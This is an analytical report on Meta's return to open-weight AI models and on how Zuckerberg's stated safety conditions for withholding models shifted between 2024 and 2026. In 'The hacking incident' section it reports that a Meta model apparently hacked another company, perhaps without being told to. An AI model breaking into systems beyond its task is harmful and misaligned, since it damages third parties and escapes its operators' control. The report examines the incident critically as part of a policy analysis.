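The least likely explanation seems to be that dangerous capabilities actually fell. Better refusals alone would not have satisfied the April rules, so Meta probably either changed its standard or lowered its estimate of the risk. The announcement isn't detailed enough to show which.

### The hacking incident

Shortly before Meta promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, one of its models reportedly hacked another company. Fortune reported this in its headline for an Associated Press story, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026). The article itself mentions the incident only in connection with a critic, Anthony Aguirre, the head of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety non-profit. He noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies on at least three occasions.

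Chan and Ortutay don't identify the Meta model or the company it hacked, or say whether a person told the model to attack. That last detail affects what the incident implies for open release. If someone gave the order, it was misuse, and downloadable weights would let others do the same without Meta noticing. If the model broke in while doing some other task, it was closer to the loss of control that Meta's framework covers, and could happen to a well-meaning user too.

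Meta promised the weights a few days after the incident, and there is no sign that the incident affected the decision. Meta does not mention it in the October announcement. It should have if the model involved was Muse Spark 1.2 or a close relative, because a real break-in at another company would be a good reason to doubt that the first Muse Spark's moderate rating for hacking still held for newer models. Anyone running Muse Spark Open on their own computers would also have to notice and stop such behaviour themselves.

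### China, desktops and a lab that had caught up

Many of Meta's reasons for returning to open weights had little to do with safety. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) linked the August announcements to competition with China. According to Kitson, Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants it to stay centred in the United States. He also expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open, and welcomes that.

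Meta called Muse Spark Open the most capable American open-weight model, and Meta's own test results support the claim. The model scored 61.8 on JobBench, a test of AI agents, about twice the score of Inkling, from the American company Thinking Machines Lab. In coding it was behind several Chinese models, scoring 76.4 on Terminal-Bench 2.1 against Kimi K3's 85. On MCP-Atlas, a test of choosing the right software tools for a task, it scored higher than all the other models Meta listed, including the Chinese ones.

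Chinese competition probably influenced Meta, but it doesn't explain the timing. Strong Chinese open models had been available since DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, and Meta still launched Muse Spark as a closed model more than a year later.

Meta also wanted its models to run on people's own machines. It tested Muse Spark Open on two linked Apple desktop computers. At one byte per weight, the model takes up 816 gigabytes, which fits in their combined memory of about 1,000 gigabytes. The computers read about 42 gigabytes of weights to produce each token, and Apple's memory can deliver 1,200 gigabytes a second. If the two machines take turns, they can produce at most about 29 tokens a second, which is much faster than most people read.

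Patience interprets the return as a way for Meta to distribute its AI on hardware it doesn't control. This fits Zuckerberg's old complaint about depending on Apple and Google, although Meta used Apple's computers for the demonstration. The demonstration also weakens one reassurance about large open models, that few people can run them. A small organisation could afford two expensive desktop computers, and nobody outside it would see what it asked the model to do. Retraining the model would still take much more hardware.

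European law may have given Meta another reason. Kitson suggests that the release suited the European Union's AI Act, which exempts truly open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks. That could help Glimmer, but it is a poor explanation for Muse Spark Open, because the larger model has a restrictive licence and, as Constantin's article notes, the exemption does not cover frontier models. In the United States, Zuckerberg was asking the government to reduce regulatory obstacles to open models, and releasing some could make his case more credible.

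The timing best fits a lab that had needed time to rebuild. By October Meta had released several newer models, so it had less reason to fear embarrassment from publishing an older one. But the release also made commercial sense. Meta had better models to sell, and its licence stopped large hosting companies from selling the open version without an agreement.

Meta now seems less worried about competitors copying its models. In August, Zuckerberg defended distillation, saying people should be free to "learn from anything you can observe". A company worried mainly about being copied would be unlikely to take that position, though Meta could still gain more from copying others than it lost.

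### Reactions to the return

Aguirre objected to Meta's whole direction. He asked how Meta or anyone else could control something far smarter than people, and called for governments to pause advanced AI development. Zuckerberg had already argued, in the essay Meta published on 10 August, that an extreme concentration of power shouldn't be treated as the only safe path. That is a fair argument against giving one company control of AI, but it doesn't address Aguirre's worry that nobody would be in control.

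Other critics liked open models but distrusted Meta's motives. Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told the Associated Press that shared access to open AI was important to protect systems such as voting and public benefits from AI hackers. But he thought that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI it had designed, and he wanted as much competition as possible. Zuckerberg made the same argument about security in 2024, and it is strongest when applied to computer security. As for competition, smaller companies can build on the Muse weights, but only on terms that Meta sets.

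Ars Technica called the August announcements another "reboot" of a struggling AI strategy. Kitson noted that Meta was keeping its most advanced model closed even though Zuckerberg had recently suggested on a podcast that it could be dangerous if competitors kept their most powerful models secret. Meta could reply that it at least publishes models close to its best, whereas most of its American rivals sell access to theirs. That reply would be more convincing if Meta also published Muse Wonder's test results, which it could do without releasing the weights.

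### The four questions for the Muse models

The weights of both Glimmer and Muse Spark Open are available, Glimmer's under an open-source licence and Muse Spark Open's with limits on commercial use. Other organisations have already published converted copies, such as Unsloth's *Muse-Spark-Open-816B-A42B-GGUF*, so Meta can't withdraw the larger model by deleting its own files.

Glimmer's published results show no dangerous ability that larger open models lacked. This is less certain for Muse Spark Open, because an earlier and probably weaker member of the same family was high-risk before mitigation. Even so, Muse Spark Open may not have given people a new ability, since Chinese models with similar knowledge were already public. It may not have been a "qualitative change" if that means a change from what the public could already download, but it was probably a very large advance over Llama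 4 Maverick, the last large model Meta had opened.

Meta's safety training should reduce casual misuse of both models. Glimmer's limited abilities are a reasonable basis for releasing it despite the risk from determined attackers. The case for releasing Muse Spark Open should depend on how it performs after attackers retrain it, or on safeguards that survive retraining.

Meta justified opening Muse Spark Open on safety grounds by saying that the model met its thresholds. Meeting them allowed Meta to release the model, but its reasons for doing so were to spread its AI widely, compete with Chinese developers and get its models onto other companies' hardware. Those reasons had existed in some form since Llama, and Meta could act on them again once it had a competitive model it was willing to give away.

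## Did Zuckerberg's stated condition change after 2024?

In the two years after the Patel interview, Zuckerberg discussed withholding models again in letters, interviews and a call with investors. He neither withdrew his safety condition nor repeated it in full in any of them. The reasons he gave changed, as did how much he committed Meta to.

### Before the interview

Zuckerberg had already expressed the idea before April 2024. In January that year, he announced on Instagram that Meta wanted to build general intelligence (AI with roughly the breadth of human abilities) and "open source it responsibly", VentureBeat reported.

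In an interview the same month, Zuckerberg said Meta would generally lean towards open source, provided that openness still made sense and was "the safe and responsible thing to do". That sentence contains both of the conditions he later gave Patel, since "makes sense" could include commercial reasons. He added that nobody wants to be "locked into doing something because you said you would", so his enthusiasm for openness should not have been taken as a promise.

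In April, Zuckerberg gave the two reasons for withholding a model separately, almost half an hour apart in the conversation, and said plainly that Meta would not open a model if the safety reason applied. His later statements were all less definite.

### The letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg published *Open Source AI is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1. It is his fullest case for open models, and it makes no exception for models too capable to release openly.

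The letter divides harm into unintentional and intentional. Zuckerberg thought open models were less likely to cause unintentional harm, such as by giving bad medical advice, because more people could examine them. For intentional harm, he proposed first asking whether a model helped people do more damage than they could with a search engine.

In the letter, Zuckerberg accepted that individuals might one day use AI to create entirely new harms. This is close to the "qualitative change" he had described in April as a possible reason to withhold a model. But in the letter he wrote that the "balance of power" would then be critical to safety, and that it would be better to have AI widely deployed so that large institutions could keep small bad actors in check. He had made this argument to Patel too, but in the letter he left out the condition. He wrote that Meta tested its models for meaningful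 harm and aimed to mitigate risks before release, but he didn't say what Meta would do if it couldn't mitigate them.

Zuckerberg's letter gives commercial reasons for releasing models but none for withholding them. Two of those reasons depend on facts that could change. He expected competition to stay so close that opening any one model would not give away a massive advantage. He also wrote that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model", so free weights would not undercut Meta's revenue. By the same logic, Meta would have a commercial reason to withhold models if it started selling access.

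### The second Patel interview

Patel interviewed Zuckerberg again in *Mark Zuckerberg — AI will write most Meta code in 18 months*, published on 29 April 2025. The open-source discussion begins at 39:49 and is largely about Llama's licence. Zuckerberg did not restate the safety condition. He mentioned safety as one of the doubts people had raised when Meta began releasing models, and said Meta's teams had done much of the hard work of answering those doubts.

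The only reason Zuckerberg gave for changing course was commercial. He said Meta would "have to reevaluate the strategy" if other good open models appeared and the licence put people off Llama. He may have meant only that Meta would relax the licence, not that it would close its models.

Patel then asked whether Meta might stop building Llama and use other companies' open models. Zuckerberg worried that those companies released open models only because they were competing with Meta, and might close them if Meta stopped competing. He gave the example of Android, which he said had become more closed over time. Less than a year later, Meta launched its own closed model.

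Near the end, Patel asked Zuckerberg about AI governance. Zuckerberg talked mostly about content moderation, where he felt he had deferred too much to the media and government. He concluded that "we need to own the decisions that we make". He was talking about social media, but he expressed no wish to let anyone else make decisions about AI.

That same week he told the technology analyst Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, that the decision to open-source a model was "downstream from the decision to build it". Meta built models for its own products and then considered sharing them. It was about to offer developers paid access to Llama through an API, but he said it would charge roughly what the service cost. Meta earned more by using its processors to improve advertising and recommendations. The commercial premise of the 2024 letter therefore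 still held in spring 2025.

### A letter in the morning, a call in the afternoon

On 30 July 2025, about two weeks after newspapers reported that Meta's new lab was discussing a closed model, Zuckerberg published a short letter titled *Personal Superintelligence*. He wrote that superintelligence, which Meta defines as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, would raise "novel safety concerns", and that Meta would need to be rigorous about mitigating the risks and "careful about what we choose to open source".

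In the letter, Zuckerberg gave only a safety reason for withholding models. He was surer than in April 2024 that the danger would come, but vaguer about what Meta would do. He had told Patel that Meta wouldn't release the model if a certain change occurred. He now wrote that safety concerns would arise and that Meta would be careful, which didn't rule out releasing every model. He named no ability that would worry him and no threshold, although Meta had published a framework with thresholds almost six months earlier.

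Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, called this a shift and thought Meta might be preparing to scale back its open releases. That was a good forecast, since Meta's next major model was closed. But the letter does not say that Meta had decided anything.

Later that day, on Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Doug Anmuth of JPMorgan asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and higher returns on its spending. Zuckerberg said he didn't think it had "particularly changed". He said Meta had always opened some models and not others, and he expected that to continue.

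He then gave two reasons for withholding models. One was the "whole different set of safety concerns" he had written about in his public letter that morning. The other was that some models were becoming too big for most people to use, so Meta would wonder whether sharing them was helpful or "primarily helping competitors". He had left this second reason out of the letter and raised it when an analyst asked about money.

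The worry about competitors was a real change. A year earlier, he had written that opening a model didn't give away a massive advantage. Three months earlier, he had told Patel that the "whole value" of a model as big as Behemoth was in distilling it into smaller ones. On the call, he treated size as a reason to doubt whether Meta should share a model at all. He didn't mention Behemoth, but it fits his description, and Meta had already delayed it.

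However, the call also contains evidence against the simplest commercial explanation, that Meta wanted to close its models to sell them. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, told investors that generative AI would not be a meaningful source of revenue in 2025 or 2026. Her statement does not rule out a concern about helping competitors, which a company can have long before it has anything to sell.

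### "The most dangerous scenario"

By August 2026, Zuckerberg was emphasising the danger of withholding models. In *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay Meta published on 10 August, he acknowledged that releasing capable models carried risks, but wrote that "the most dangerous scenario" would be leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves". He argued that a lab that does this is on the way to a single superintelligence that no other system can check, however much it "rationalizes" the choice in terms of responsibility and safety.

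This can be consistent with his 2024 condition, although it sounds like a rejection of it. The condition allowed Meta to withhold a model's weights if publishing them wasn't responsible, and a lab can release a model without publishing its weights. Zuckerberg made this distinction himself a few weeks later on the Sources podcast, where he objected to labs keeping models that nobody outside can use in any form. According to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’*, he criticised labs for training more advanced models and "not even releasing them", then added that not everything Meta did was open source either.

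The essay's claim and the 2024 condition are compatible in most cases. For example, if a model is safe behind Meta's filters but dangerous as a download, Meta can put it into WhatsApp without releasing the weights, which satisfies both. Zuckerberg also wrote that Meta's board would approve safety criteria for releases, and such criteria would be pointless if withholding a model were always wrong.

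Meta's April 2026 framework and the essay conflict when a model is too dangerous to release even as a closed product. The framework would keep such a model inside the company, which the essay calls the most dangerous situation. As a partial solution, Zuckerberg proposes that labs share unfinished versions of new models with the government so that it can protect important systems before the public gets access. This would let the government examine the model but wouldn't give the public the means to check it.

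AI that improves itself raises a similar problem. Zuckerberg wrote that any lab that didn't devote substantial computing power to self-improvement would fall behind, so Meta would have to do it too. Meta would then be running a powerful system for its own purposes. His safeguard is that the "significant majority" of computing power should serve people's own goals, but he also calculated that self-improvement might get 100 times more intelligence from the same electricity. If so, a system with 10% of the computing power could have about 11 times the effective capacity of the other 90% (10 × 100 compared with 90). He recognised this danger and hoped that several labs would reach self-improvement at about the same time.

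The essay weakens the condition even where it doesn't contradict it. On biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg called for humility because there were few precedents to show how likely an attack was. He wanted labs to keep reducing the risks in their models and governments to control dangerous materials, but he wrote that "if we begin to see harmful examples emerge", then "we should adjust our strategy". The 2024 condition required Meta to judge a model before opening it. Waiting for harmful examples is reasonable for a product Meta can withdraw, but it is a poor approach for downloadable weights, which Meta can't recall.

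He also tied the case for delay to how far American labs were ahead of foreign ones. If they led by more than a few months, taking longer to mitigate new risks might be safer. Otherwise, delaying a release by even a month might lose them the lead and make things worse. Under the 2024 condition, a model's danger was a reason to withhold it regardless of what other countries were doing.

The essay's best argument for release is still computer security, as it was in 2024. Zuckerberg pointed out that companies such as Hugging Face had recently relied on open models to patch their systems while dealing with security incidents. He didn't mention that one of Meta's own models had hacked another company days earlier, as Chan and Ortutay reported, though a fair account of the evidence would have included it.

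### What each statement can prove

| Statement | Reason for withholding a model | Who decides | What it commits Meta to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview, January 2024 | Safety, and whether openness "makes sense" | Meta | Nothing |
| Podcast, April 2024 | Safety, and separately whether openness helps Meta | Meta | Not opening a model if its abilities have changed and Meta thinks release irresponsible |
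| Letter, July 2024 | None | Meta | Testing and mitigation, with no stated limit |
| Podcast, April 2025 | None on safety; a possible commercial rethink | Meta | Nothing |
| Letter, July 2025 | Safety | Meta | Being "careful" |
| Earnings call, July 2025 | Safety and competition | Meta | Nothing |
| Essay, August 2026 | Safety criteria, which it doesn't specify | Meta, with criteria its board approves | Board review of releases |

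Zuckerberg made his most definite commitment on a podcast, which is the weakest place for one. A podcast answer, especially an unprepared one, is good evidence of what a chief executive was thinking that day, but it doesn't show that anyone else at the company had agreed to it or even knew about it. Zuckerberg's answer carries more weight than usual because he controls most of Meta's votes and can turn his opinions into policy, though he can also change his mind without telling anyone.

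Zuckerberg's failure to repeat the condition on the April 2025 podcast is weak evidence that it had changed. Patel may simply not have asked about it. The omission from his July 2024 letter is more significant, because he chose the subject and had time to revise. He wrote at length about the safety of open models but left out the exception he had described three months earlier, presumably on purpose. However, he wrote the letter to persuade people, and a list of exceptions would have weakened it.

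American securities law punishes companies that knowingly mislead investors, so executives on an earnings call have a strong reason to describe the present accurately. The statement that Meta had never opened everything is therefore reliable, but forecasts are less so. The call began with a warning that results might differ from what executives said, and Zuckerberg spoke only of what he "would expect". He also told investors that Meta was making good progress towards Llama 4.1 and 4.2, but neither appeared in the following year.

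Meta's published framework is the best evidence of company policy, because employees are supposed to follow it and outsiders can compare it with Meta's behaviour. Meta replaced the first version after 14 months, but where the framework and the essay conflict, the framework should still count for more. Zuckerberg doesn't say in the essay that he is changing the rule against releasing a model that remains high-risk, and Meta still cited the framework's thresholds when it opened Muse Spark two months later.

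### Consistent or convenient?

Zuckerberg says his position never changed, and the dates support him on the main point. In January and April 2024, before Llama 4's poor reception and before the new lab existed, he reserved the right to withhold models, so he didn't invent the reservation to excuse a closed model. He repeated it to investors in July 2025 and on the Sources podcast in September 2026. The April 2024 statement is especially credible because he was promoting an open model that day, and an unqualified promise would have pleased developers more.

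The reservation is so broad that it fits almost anything Meta might do, which weakens this defence. The reservation can't explain why Zuckerberg stressed the benefits of openness in July 2024, caution in July 2025 and the danger of withholding models in August 2026.

The other reading is that Zuckerberg's emphasis changed with Meta's commercial position. In July 2024, Meta had one of the best open models and no business that sold access to models, and he argued that open models were safer. In July 2025, its largest model was in trouble, its new lab was considering a closed one, and he wrote about being careful. By August 2026, Meta was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, and he warned in an essay about labs that kept their best models to themselves. Ars Technica described the essay as an attempt to distinguish Meta from those two companies.

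The essay's circumstances fit this reading well. Zuckerberg had previewed its argument in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). The next day, Meta reported that its free cash flow, the money left after operating costs and investment, had fallen 91% from a year earlier. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta earnings reveal cash flow drops 91%*, quoted an analyst who linked the article to a wider advertising and media campaign about Meta's AI. Nolan noted that Meta released Muse Glimmer on the same day as the essay. In *Zuckerberg on his pro-AI manifesto*, Zuckerberg told Heath (2026) that he chose the timing because Meta was "very close to having substantially stronger models" and he wanted people to understand his values first.

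404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Posts Deranged 6,500-Word Essay About Giving Everyone AI Superintelligence* said that Zuckerberg posts such essays every so often to serve his company's interests. That is probably true, but an argument that serves Meta can still be right. He had also told Patel in 2024 that he worried more about concentrated power than about AI doing harm by itself.

Zuckerberg became more enthusiastic about open models in the summer of 2026, even though Meta had begun charging for Muse Spark by July, which removed one of the letter's main reasons for openness. His views therefore did not simply follow revenue. Commercial motives could still explain the change, because Meta was not yet protecting a profitable business. Zuckerberg promised "very aggressive and attractive" prices, and the journalist Martin Peers thought Meta meant to spend a fortune subsidising the model to win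 customers from its rivals. For a company in that position, spreading its models widely is good business, whether they are open or closed.

The essay also defines the danger in a way that suits Meta. A lab that restricts a powerful model to a few users looks dangerous by its standard, while a company that offers a closed assistant to billions of people looks safe. Yet those people would depend on Meta's filters, prices and continued goodwill, the kind of dependence Zuckerberg resented when Apple had the power. In a passage on competition with China, he wrote that even a two-month lead over other models was "incredibly valuable". Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 just over two months after launching the closed version.

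In July 2025, Zuckerberg said that Meta's AI systems had begun to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. Anyone who believed that should have become more worried about safety, which could be an innocent explanation for his caution at the time. But models were much more capable a year later, so by the same reasoning he should have become even more cautious. He could answer that concentrated power had also become more dangerous. That would explain why he wanted wider access, but not why he was now willing to wait for harmful examples before changing course on biological risks.

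The dates therefore partly support both readings. Zuckerberg consistently reserved the right to withhold models, but the reasons he stressed mostly suited Meta at the time. He never gave up the 2024 condition, but by 2026 it remained mainly in Meta's framework, and his public arguments had moved towards release.
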